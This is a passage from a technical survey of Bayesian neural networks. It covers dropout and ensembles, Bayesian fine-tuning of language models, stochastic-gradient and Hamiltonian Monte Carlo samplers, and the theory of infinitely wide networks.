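The theorem doesn't extend to ReLUs, which aren't odd functions, and Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that very wide ReLU networks can still fit. On the other data sets they tried, though, wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse. The MNIST results for the Gaussian prior show the same tendency, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Extra units can do serious harm when the posterior is approximated by independent Gaussians, so Neal's case for wide networks depends on averaging over something close to the true posterior.

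### Are dropout and ensembles Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout's training objective approximates F for a specific model and prior. They also found that networks trained with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty, which suggests that the data had some influence on it.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the data, whereas users often set the dropout rate without using them. They found it more plausible to view dropout as an average over networks that share weights. If ten cases and ten thousand cases lead to the same fitted weights, the variance formula gives the same dropout variance for both, but a posterior would be much narrower for ten thousand. Foong and colleagues cite a proof by Osband and colleagues that in linear models, with a fixed dropout rate and penalty, the uncertainty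 doesn't shrink as data accumulate. They also cite work by Hron and colleagues showing that the dropout objective is not strictly a version of F.

A defender can reply that the derivation requires the weight-decay penalty to fall as the data set grows, and that later versions learn the dropout rate. These points address the complaint about fixed settings, but the convexity result still applies because it holds for any dropout rate.

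Deep ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Their inventors did not consider the method Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and expresses uncertainty about which one, so with enough data it concentrates on the best setting. An ensemble keeps combining its networks however much data there is, which may work better if none of them is correct. Wilson and Izmailov do consider ensembles Bayesian, because they see the aim as approximating the predictive integral, and a few networks from different peaks of the posterior may do this better than many samples around one peak.

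In linear regression, training error usually has a single minimum, so every member of an ensemble would find the same weights. The ensemble would show no epistemic uncertainty, even with very little data, though the Bayesian posterior would still have a spread. Deep networks in an ensemble disagree because training can end at different weights, and their disagreement may overstate or understate the uncertainty. Coker and colleagues note that He and colleagues (2020) found a Bayesian interpretation for ensembles of very wide networks, but it relies on a modified training procedure.

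Dropout therefore seems best described as a crude variational approximation, and ensembles as a form of averaging that sometimes resembles the Bayesian one. Good benchmark results don't settle how Bayesian these methods are, because a method can be well calibrated on a particular test without being close to the posterior.

### Language models

Large language models have billions of weights, so training one even five times is usually impractical. Most Bayesian work on these models concerns fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, often with a small data set. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning technique, freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 8, this reduces the number of weights to train for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from 16.8 million to 65,536.

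Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the model as usual and then fits a Laplace approximation to only the added weights. It considerably improved calibration on multiple-choice questions in tests with the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. BLoB, from 2024, instead learns means and variances during fine-tuning, as Bayes by Backprop does. It saves memory by treating only one of the two thin matrices as random. A later method, Training-Free Bayesianization, adds noise to already fine-tuned weights and searches for the largest amount that doesn't noticeably harm performance, so the size of its error bars depends partly on how much harm the user will tolerate.

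All three methods treat the original model as known, so they can represent uncertainty about what the fine-tuning data imply, but not about what the model learned before fine-tuning.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues showed that variational training of a whole large network had also become practical, using an optimizer called IVON. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of squared slopes for each weight and uses it to set the step size. IVON instead keeps a running estimate of the curvature, which sets both the step size and the variance of that weight's Gaussian, so it needs nearly the same computing resources as Adam. It matched or outperformed Adam in training GPT-2 (an early language model) and image-recognition networks from scratch, and gave better estimates of uncertainty. Its Gaussians are still independent, so these results show that the approximation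 can be useful at scale, but not that it is close to the posterior.

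## 2011 to 2026: sampling the posterior of modern networks

By 2011, most people trained networks on minibatches, small random subsets of the data, and adjusted the weights after each one. HMC needs all the data for every step, so researchers tried to build samplers that need only a minibatch per step.

### Adding noise to ordinary training

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned ordinary training into a sampler by adding random noise to every step. Their method, SGLD, takes a minibatch of n cases from the N in the training set and changes the weights by

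Δw = (ε/2) [∇ log P(w) + (N/n) Σᵢ ∇ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + η,

where the sum covers the minibatch and η is Gaussian noise with variance ε for each weight. The factor N/n scales up the minibatch's slope to estimate the slope for all the data. Without η, this is ordinary minibatch training with a penalty from the prior. With all the data in every step, it is the Langevin method that Neal compared with HMC, minus the acceptance test.

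The choice of minibatch also adds noise, with variance ε²V/4, where V is the variance of the estimated slope. This variance shrinks faster than that of the deliberate noise as the step size ε falls. Suppose the posterior for a single weight is a standard Gaussian and V is 100. With a fixed step size of 0.01, the samples have a variance of 1.25 instead of 1. With a step size of 0.0001, the variance is only 0.3% too large, but the sampler needs about a hundred times as many steps to explore the posterior as thoroughly.

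Welling and Teh therefore reduce ε gradually. The step sizes must sum to infinity so that the weights can travel any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the minibatch noise dies away. They justify omitting the acceptance test on the grounds that rejections would become rare as the steps shrink. In a logistic regression with 123 inputs and 32,561 cases, accuracy settled before the program had read through the data once, but the paper did not include a neural network.

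Welling and Teh warned that SGLD was "not a silver bullet". Once the steps are small enough to sample correctly, the method explores by a random walk. With N data points and minibatches of size n, it needs on the order of N/n steps to cross the posterior, which amounts to processing the whole data set.

### Wind and friction

Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, tried to keep HMC's momentum as well. They proved that simply using the minibatch slope in each leapfrog step samples from the wrong distribution. The noise in that slope acts like a random wind on Neal's sliding puck, adding energy on average. With a noise variance V of 100 and a step size of 0.01, it adds 0.005 units per step. The total energy for one Gaussian weight should average 1, but after 1,000 steps without redrawing the momentum it would average about 6, so the samples would spread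 too far.

An acceptance test could correct the error caused by minibatch noise, but each test needs all the data. Frequent tests would cancel the computation saved by using minibatches, while a test after a long trajectory would reject most proposals. Chen and colleagues instead add friction, which removes a fraction of the momentum at each step. If the friction matches the strength of the noise, it removes energy as fast as the noise adds it, and the method samples from the posterior in the limit of small steps. The strength of the noise is uncertain in practice, so the user chooses a larger friction and the program adds extra noise to balance it.

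The method, SGHMC, resembles the noisy variant of HMC that Neal ran without an acceptance test in 1993. Chen and colleagues note that renewing part of the momentum at each step, as both methods do, helps little when the gradients are exact but is crucial when they are noisy. With very strong friction, the momentum fades almost at once and SGHMC becomes SGLD.

### What a subset of the data leaves out

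Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argued that subsampling generally destroys the efficiency that makes HMC worth using. If a whole trajectory uses one subset, it follows an approximate posterior based on that subset, and smaller steps only make it follow that approximation more accurately. In one of his examples, the task is to estimate the mean of 500 numbers that have a standard deviation of 2. Using a subset of ten typically shifts the center of the posterior by about seven posterior standard deviations, and using half the data still shifts it by about one.

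Choosing a new subset of the data for each step lets the errors partly cancel. They are sure to cancel fully only if the trajectory uses every subset equally often, for example by going through them all forward and then backward. Such a trajectory is a form of leapfrog on the full data, so it leaves no data out. Neal's partial gradients work this way, and an acceptance test on all the data corrects the remaining error. SGLD and SGHMC neither balance the subsets this way nor apply an acceptance test.

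The bias from subsampling is small when the data are highly redundant, and it grows with the number of parameters. Betancourt saw little hope for subsampling when data are sparse relative to the model's complexity, and many networks have more weights than training cases. But he tested sample accuracy on simple Gaussian distributions, and a sampler can misrepresent a network's posterior and still predict well. Checking whether minibatch samplers do this required a trustworthy sample from the posterior of a realistic network.

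### HMC on 512 processors

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues set out to produce that reference sample, however much computation it took. They ran HMC with all the training data in every step. They skipped the acceptance test while each chain settled down, then applied it after every trajectory. Their main network was a ResNet-20, an image-recognition network with 20 layers and, in its standard form, about 270,000 weights. They replaced its ReLUs with smoother units, which raised the acceptance rate. They also replaced batch normalization, a common component that makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch. A second network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

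For the image tests they used 40,960 training pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, divided evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. They set the length of each trajectory from the prior. If a weight has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation α, the exact motion repeats every 2πα units of time. After a quarter of that time, the position depends only on the initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. The posterior standard deviations of most weights turned out to be close to the prior's, which supports this choice. It requires very long trajectories:

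| | CIFAR-10 images | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog steps per sample | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |
| Chains | 3 | 3 |
| Samples discarded from each chain | 50 | 50 |
| Samples kept in total | 720 | 1,200 |

Each CIFAR-10 chain took about 12 days, at an hour per sample. The three chains together required more than 60 million passes through the training images, compared with 500 for one ordinary network.

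Izmailov and colleagues then compared other methods' CIFAR-10 predictions with HMC's. In the last column of this table, 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
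| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGHMC, step size varied in cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, but the best version of SGHMC matched HMC's accuracy with far less computation. The bias that worried Betancourt evidently did little harm to accuracy here, though it may help explain why SGHMC's probabilities still differed from HMC's. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than the variational method's were, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles are a reasonable approximation to Bayesian averaging.

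None of the networks in this comparison used data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images and usually improves accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues left it out because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. The results therefore don't show that HMC would beat ordinary training with data augmentation.

HMC was not the best calibrated method either. Ordinary training was overconfident, while HMC was somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-10, and the predicted probabilities of the ensemble and the variational method came closest to the observed frequencies. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at recognizing images unlike its training data. It scored 0.88 for photographs of house numbers, against 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a method designed for the task, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. HMC did surprisingly badly at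 classifying corrupted versions of the test images, and this failure led to further work on priors.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with R̂, a standard statistic that compares the variation among pooled samples with the variation within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains agree. With three long chains, a value of 1.1 means the chain averages scatter by about a quarter of the spread within a chain. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but very large for some weights.

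Disagreement about weights can be harmless, since renumbering 16 hidden units gives about 21 trillion equivalent settings of the weights. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, consider weight-based checks uninformative for this reason and warn that prediction-based checks can also mislead.

The samples are also relevant to Neal's objection to Gaussian approximations. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from a single chain. The samples lay on three seemingly separate peaks, which no Gaussian could represent. A chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so these were probably connected outside that plane. For the same total computation, using two or three chains improved predictions only slightly over using one, which suggests that a single chain can reach a wide variety of functions.

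Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, examined the same samples and judged them less favorably. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% under some types of corruption. To measure how much disagreement the limited number of samples could cause, they made artificial chains by resampling the first one. These agreed on at least 94% of images in every test. The real chains must therefore have covered different parts of the posterior, and more chains would probably have covered others.

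The two findings are compatible because R̂ can be low even when chains differ slightly, and slight differences can change the top class when two classes are nearly tied. Some differences also appear on corrupted images but not on the original test images. The HMC predictions are therefore an imperfect standard. One chain differed from the other two by 0.074, three quarters of the gap between HMC and the best version of SGHMC. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls such runs a gold-standard reference. They are the most careful available for networks of this size, but their samples only approximate the posterior.

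### Making only some weights random

Sampling fewer weights might be better, since even 512 processors could not sample every weight faithfully. Sharma and colleagues proved that a network can represent any continuous distribution of targets, to any accuracy, with only as many random biases as it has outputs. The biases supply noise, and the rest of the network reshapes it into the target distribution. For example, to predict a number with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), the network needs one Gaussian value z and fixed weights that compute m(x) + s(x)z. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right epistemic uncertainty.

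They therefore tested partly random networks with four methods on eight data sets. In a small problem with about 50 data points, they trained a network normally and then used HMC to sample only the first layer's weights. The error bars widened between groups of points much as they did when HMC sampled every weight, and computation was about seven times faster. On standard regression problems, sampling more of the weights helped at first and then made little difference. When the test cases came from a gap in the training data, sampling more weights eventually made predictions worse.

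The variational method benefited most clearly from having fewer random weights. On CIFAR-10, a large network with every weight random reached 94.7% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.214, both worse than ordinary training (95.6% and 0.187). With only the last block and the output layer random, accuracy was again 95.6% and the negative log-likelihood fell to 0.168. This may mean only that a poor approximation does less damage when it covers fewer weights. The HMC tests are better evidence that many weights can stay fixed, but they used small networks. The best choice of random weights also varied with the method, so users would have to find it by experiment.

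### Neal's return to large networks

Neal returned to the subject in his 2022 talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto. He wanted to know how far exact sampling could scale to larger problems, and had just released a new version of his software that could use graphics processors (GPUs).

In his first example, Neal used 1,776 features to predict whether a molecule produces a biological response, with 3,000 training cases. The features seemed to fall into six groups, so he gave each group its own small hidden layer, with hyperparameters for the relevance of each group and of the inputs within it. The network had 17,457 parameters. One GPU completed 4,000 trajectories of 2,500 leapfrog steps in ten hours. In the thesis, his robot-arm runs had taken 19 hours for a network with 82 weights.

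The second example was CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images and a network of 239,370 parameters. The run of 500 iterations took 11 days on one GPU. Each iteration made 200 passes through the training images, for a total of 100,000 passes, about a six-hundredth of the number that Izmailov and colleagues used. Only the last 200 iterations were exact, because Neal omitted the acceptance test for the first 300, when the chain was still far from the posterior.

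Neal listed several ways to speed up HMC, including the partial gradients and windows from his early work. Another is to use short trajectories and renew only part of the momentum between them, which allows more frequent updates of the hyperparameters. But a rejection must reverse the momentum, which sends the weights back the way they came. A method Neal published in 2020 reduces this problem by clustering the rejections.

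Neal was puzzled by two of Izmailov and colleagues' results: the prior variance had little effect, and HMC gave poor predictions on altered data. The researchers had kept the prior variance fixed during each run. Neal wanted to repeat the tests with step sizes suited to each weight and with hyperparameters inferred from the data.

### Starting from trained networks

Other researchers gave up exactness to save time. A chain that starts from random weights can spend most of its run reaching a region of high probability, or get stuck before it does. Ordinary training finds such regions quickly, so in 2024 Sommer and colleagues trained an ensemble and started a separate No-U-Turn chain from each member. Sampling still took far longer than training.

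Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced the No-U-Turn sampler with one in which the weights move at constant speed. The slope of the posterior steers them but doesn't speed them up or slow them down:

dw = u dt, du = (I − uuᵀ) [∇ log P(w | D) dt / (d − 1) + η dB].

Here u is a vector of length 1 giving the direction of travel, d is the number of weights, and dB is random noise of strength η that gradually turns the path. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any push along the direction of travel, which keeps the speed constant. This motion leaves the posterior unchanged even without noise, whereas HMC has to draw new momenta to reach different energy levels.

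The method, called MILE, has no acceptance test. Energy errors grow with the number of weights, so with a test the sampler would need ever smaller steps in larger networks. MILE instead adjusts the step size to keep the energy error per weight small, which leaves some bias. Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradient calculations per step, or 120,000 calculations in total. The No-U-Turn chains needed up to 1.1 million.

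For two regression problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, these are the average log probabilities of the test targets (higher is better) and the times in minutes:

| Method | Bike rentals, log probability | Bike rentals, time | Protein structure, log probability | Protein structure, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble alone | 0.390 | 5.7 | −1.024 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble, then No-U-Turn | 0.625 | 48.3 more | −0.760 | 152.9 more |
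| Ensemble, then MILE | 0.645 | 5.4 more | −0.750 | 19.5 more |

The gains were smaller in classification. MILE raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.5% for a network with 61,706 weights that identified items of clothing. It made no real difference for one of the IMDB networks, which had 68,448 weights. The largest network tested had 106,190 weights.

MILE gives every chain equal weight, so it does not solve the problem Neal saw in pooling runs from separate peaks. Sommer and colleagues cite evidence from Wiese and colleagues (2023) that a single No-U-Turn chain doesn't explore enough peaks, so they use the ensemble to explore more of them. Each chain then explores the area around one trained network.

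### Millions of weights, without the acceptance test

MILE still needs all the data for every step. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops minibatch versions, which extend the approach to networks with millions of weights. Sommer and Rügamer report results from these and two other minibatch samplers, and argue that sampling now takes about as long as training once each chain has a good starting point. The sizes show how much difference exactness makes:

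| Work | Weights sampled | Acceptance test on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Neal, molecules | 17,457 | yes |
| Neal, CIFAR-10 | 239,370 | in the last 200 of 500 iterations |
| Izmailov and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 270,000 | yes, for the samples kept |
| Sommer and colleagues, largest network | 106,190 | no |
| Minibatch MILE, ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | no |
| Minibatch MILE, vision transformer | 22 million | no |
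| Paulin and colleagues (2025), image network | 73 million | no |
| Duffield and colleagues (2025), part of Llama 3 | 218 million | no |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reached an average log probability of −0.26 and an accuracy of 91% with minibatch MILE, compared with −0.30 and 90% for an ensemble. Duffield and colleagues used SGHMC to sample 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. This raised the score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5, but slightly worsened the model's predictions of English text.

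Sommer and Rügamer, who helped develop MILE, chose these examples to support their case. They concede that no one can guarantee convergence in networks this large, but defend sampling as a more flexible approximation than a Gaussian. They regard the bias from omitting the acceptance test as usually smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. This claim is plausible when the step size is small, but there is no exact sample from a network with millions of weights to check it against.

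Many new samplers have not yet been tested on networks of that size. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) tests its sampler on a network with 550 parameters. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) tries to reduce computation by moving a population of networks toward the posterior while adding the data one minibatch at a time. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) uses continuous-time samplers because they extend naturally to priors that allow a weight to be exactly zero.

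Even when sampling is no slower than training, prediction is still slow. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They recommend storing all the samples and compressing them into a smaller, more informative set, but how to do this well is an open problem.

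## 2014 to 2026: infinite width returns in deep learning theory

Sampling and approximation methods both start from a chosen prior over weights. From 2014, theorists returned to Neal's question of what such a prior implies about the functions a network computes, now for networks with many layers.

### Very deep priors and the test of input connections

Neal had warned that a very deep random network loses information about its inputs, and suggested connecting the inputs to every hidden layer. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues examined both ideas in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (2014), using deep Gaussian processes, which are equivalent to networks that alternate infinitely wide layers with narrow ones.

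With one unit per narrow layer, the slope of the whole function is the product of the layers' slopes, which are independent Gaussians if each layer is smooth. If the scales keep the average size of the slope at 1, its typical size still falls by about a third with each layer, to about 0.017 after ten, while rare, very large slopes keep the average up. The function is therefore nearly flat almost everywhere, with occasional sudden changes. With several units per layer, the output soon responds to only one direction of change in the input, so later layers can't use two separate properties of the input.

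Duvenaud and colleagues then gave every layer the original input as well as the previous layer's output. Even with 50 layers, the functions usually stayed sensitive to several directions. They called their analysis a "vindication" of Neal's claims. However, they only examined functions drawn from the prior and did not test predictions on data. This loss of sensitivity also hardly arose in networks with more than 100 units per layer, even at a depth of hundreds of layers.

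They also worked out a limit for infinite depth. Take the covariance function exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, and compose it with itself repeatedly. The covariance tends to 1 for every pair of inputs, so the functions become constant. With input connections, it tends instead to the solution k of

k − ln k = 1 + d²/2.

This gives a correlation of 0.30 at a distance of 1 and 0.90 at a distance of 0.1. Nearby inputs stay correlated, so the functions remain learnable. But the correlation falls below 1 roughly in proportion to the distance, as it does for Brownian functions. The functions are therefore rough, even though every layer is smooth.

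*How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) proved that the collapse happens under certain conditions. If each layer has m units, whose functions have variance σ² and length scale w, then each layer multiplies the expected squared gap between the outputs at two inputs by at most mσ²/w². If that factor is 1/2, twenty layers shrink the expected squared gap about a million times. The bound rises with m, so wide layers can avoid the collapse.

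The proof does not hold if every layer also receives the input, which suggested that this change, Neal's remedy, prevents the collapse. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) proved that it does for deep Gaussian processes. With infinitely many layers, the outputs at two different inputs are certain to differ by more than any given amount.

### A covariance for every layer

If all the hidden layers are wide, the whole network tends to a single Gaussian process. Neal had expected this result, and two groups derived it at about the same time. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) gave a practical way to compute the covariance, and Matthews and colleagues gave the more general proof.

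The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Give each weight a variance of σ_w² divided by the number of units feeding into it, which is Neal's scaling, and each bias a variance of σ_b². With d inputs, the totals entering the first hidden layer have covariance

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d.

Each unit applies a function φ to its total. The totals formed from that layer's outputs then have covariance

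K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z′)],

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the covariances given by K. Repeating this step once per hidden layer gives the covariance of the output. Each step uses only three numbers for a pair of inputs: the variance at each input and the covariance between them.

For ReLUs the average has an exact formula, which Cho and Saul had found in 2009:

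K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(K(x, x) K(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ],

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two totals.

Take σ_b = 0 and σ_w² = 2, and suppose the totals entering the first hidden layer have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Then θ is 60 degrees, or π/3, and

K_next(x, x′) = (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/π = 0.609.

The variance stays at 1, so the correlation has risen from 0.5 to 0.61. It reaches 0.68 after two hidden layers, 0.74 after three and 0.90 after ten. Deep ReLU networks therefore make different inputs look alike, whereas the step units in Neal's analysis made similar inputs look unrelated.

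With tanh units, similar inputs drift apart from layer to layer if the weights have a large variance, and all inputs become alike if the biases dominate. Lee and colleagues found that the Gaussian process classified images best near the boundary between these two regimes, where the differences between inputs fade most slowly. The range of good settings narrowed as they added layers.

They then compared the Gaussian processes with ordinary trained networks, treating class labels as numerical targets. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 53.1% for the best trained ReLU network. On the MNIST digits, the figures were 98.8% and 98.6%. The Gaussian process's predicted variance also correlated strongly with its error. These networks had no convolutional layers and were much less accurate than the best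 image classifiers of the time.

### What had to be proved

Neal's argument for one hidden layer relies on the units' contributions being exactly independent. In a deeper network of finite width, the second-layer units' contributions are not independent, because they all receive the same first-layer outputs, so anything unusual in those outputs affects all of them.

The ReLU example shows how strong this dependence is. Given the first layer's weights, the totals entering the second layer are independent Gaussians with a shared variance that depends on those weights. The standard central limit theorem doesn't allow for the dependence this creates between the totals. The shared variance averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(5/H), or 32% for 50 first-layer units and 3% for 5,000.

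Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by making the first layer infinitely wide before widening the second, and so on. Matthews and colleagues proved the limit for layers that widen together, even at very different rates. Their proof relies on the units in a layer being exchangeable, meaning that renumbering them doesn't change their joint distribution. A central limit theorem from 1958 covers exchangeable quantities if they are uncorrelated, if their squares become uncorrelated in the limit, and if very large values are rare enough. Matthews and colleagues checked these conditions one layer at a time. Their theorem covers any continuous φ whose size grows at most linearly, which includes ReLUs and tanh.

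Other researchers extended the result to convolutional networks, where width means the number of filters in a layer, and to networks with attention layers, which are central to language models. By 2019, Greg Yang had proved it for a very broad class of feedforward and recurrent designs. A few designs have limits that aren't Gaussian.

### Does the posterior converge too?

All these theorems concern the prior, and data could in principle favor just the functions on which a finite network and its limit disagree. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the posterior over functions also converges.

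The proof is short. Let L(f) be the likelihood and g(f) any bounded, continuous quantity that depends on the function. By Bayes' rule, its posterior average is

E[g(f) L(f)] / E[L(f)],

where both averages are over the prior. If L is itself bounded and continuous and depends only on the outputs at the training inputs, the convergence of the prior makes both averages converge. Their ratio then converges too, unless the data are impossible under the limiting prior. Gaussian noise of fixed size meets these conditions, as does the usual likelihood for classification. The mean and variance of a prediction aren't bounded quantities, so they need a further condition on the prior.

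Hron and colleagues checked the result with rejection sampling, the method Neal had used for his six data points. They tested four widths, from 1 to 1,000 units per layer. At each width, they drew two million networks from the prior and kept between 3,187 and 8,596. At the largest width, the posterior mean and error bars were indistinguishable from the Gaussian process's.

Matthews and colleagues had made a similar comparison on six small data sets, using HMC and a network with three hidden layers of 50 units each. The network and the Gaussian process agreed closely on five of them, but the finite network did significantly better on the sixth, which involved predicting the drag on yacht hulls from six measurements. On one data set, sampling from the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. Matthews and colleagues concluded that some published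 results for Bayesian networks would have been much the same with a Gaussian process, and recommended that researchers routinely compare the two.

Hron and colleagues proved that, after rescaling for width, the posterior for any fixed set of weights converges to the prior as the network widens, with only the output bias still affected by the data. The data still change the posterior over functions through slight dependences among a very large number of weights. This explains why variational approximations that treat the weights as independent can fail to reflect the data.

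### The neural tangent kernel

Most networks are trained by gradient descent, without any averaging over a posterior. Very wide networks trained this way also have a limit described by a covariance function, but a different one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined it as

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w),

where the sum covers all the weights. It measures how much a training step that changes the output at x′ also changes the output at x. With squared error and a small step size η, one step changes f(x) by

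−η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

In a finite network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes as training updates them. Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes very little, but together the changes are enough to fit the data. Training then follows a linear equation with an exact solution.

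The tangent kernel has its own layer-by-layer rule:

Θ_next = K_next + Θ × σ_w² E[φ′(z) φ′(z′)],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. K_next comes from training the newest layer and the other term from training the layers before it. In the ReLU example, the factor multiplying Θ is (π − θ)/π, or 2/3, and Θ starts at 0.5, the same as K. With one hidden layer, Θ_next between the two inputs is therefore 0.609 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.942, and at a single input it is 1 + 1 = 2.

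Suppose the only training case is a target of 1 at x, without noise. These are the predictions at x′:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gradient training from many random starts | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Gradient training gives a mean of 0.942/2, the ratio of the two values of Θ. The variance is the spread across networks trained from different random initializations.

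Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived this distribution for the general case. The two methods agree if gradient descent adjusts only the last layer's weights, because Θ then equals K. They also agree if Θ is a constant multiple of K, as in a network without biases whose hidden units only form weighted sums. Otherwise, the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

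This affects the uncertainty of deep ensembles. For noise-free data, the Gaussian process formula gives the lowest variance achievable by any linear combination of the training targets. An ensemble of very wide networks therefore shows at least as much uncertainty as the posterior, as in the table. With noisy data, the ensemble can show less. If every network fits the noisy targets exactly, the networks all agree at the training inputs, where a Bayesian would still be uncertain about the function.

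### Finite networks against infinite ones

In the largest comparison, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and computed both infinite-width predictions for each design. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 filters. One convolutional design passed the features from every image position separately to the output layer. The other first averaged each feature over the whole image, a step known as pooling. These are the percentages of test images classified correctly, with basic training and no data augmentation:

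| Design | One finite network | 64 finite networks averaged | Infinite, Bayesian | Infinite, gradient-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.0 | 77.0 |

For the first two designs, the infinite network was about ten percentage points better than one finite network. Averaging 64 finite networks removed this difference, so most of the single network's disadvantage came from its random starting weights. With pooling, even one finite network did better than either infinite version. The Bayesian limit usually outperformed the gradient-trained one and used about half as much memory and computation.

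The results depend heavily on how the finite networks are trained. For the convolutional design without pooling, combining weight decay with early stopping raised accuracy from about 61% to 76%, well above the infinite versions. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to convolutional layers treating a feature the same way wherever it appears in an image. Without pooling, this property has no effect on predictions in the infinite-width limit.

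Data augmentation widened the gap. The best finite networks then reached 69.4%, 85.6% and 86.7% for the three designs, compared with 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8% for the Bayesian limit. Computing the covariances for the pooled design took about 1,200 GPU hours even without augmentation.

Lee and colleagues found that finite networks predicted better when they multiplied each layer's weight-decay penalty by the number of units feeding into it, instead of using the usual equal penalty for every layer. This supports Neal's scaling of the prior, which implies the same rule for the output weights.

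### Limits that keep hidden features

The strong results for pooled convolutional networks made it harder to ignore Neal's and MacKay's old objection that a network in the Gaussian limit can't discover hidden features. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, blamed this for the performance gap between infinite Bayesian networks and the best finite ones. An infinite network's hyperparameters completely determine its covariance function, so the data can't change which inputs the network treats as similar.

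In a finite network the covariance varies with the weights. This variation, 32% for 50 ReLUs, complicates the proof of the Gaussian limit, but it also lets the posterior favor weights that give a more suitable covariance. Aitchison proposed keeping some of this flexibility by placing narrow layers between infinitely wide ones, much as in a deep Gaussian process. He showed that flexible networks have an advantage when the prior doesn't match the problem.

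Another approach is to change the scaling. Neal rejected output weights that shrink as 1/H, because the prior then collapses to a flat function. But the posterior can be interesting if the data are strong enough to overcome this. Take

f(x) = (1/H) Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x),

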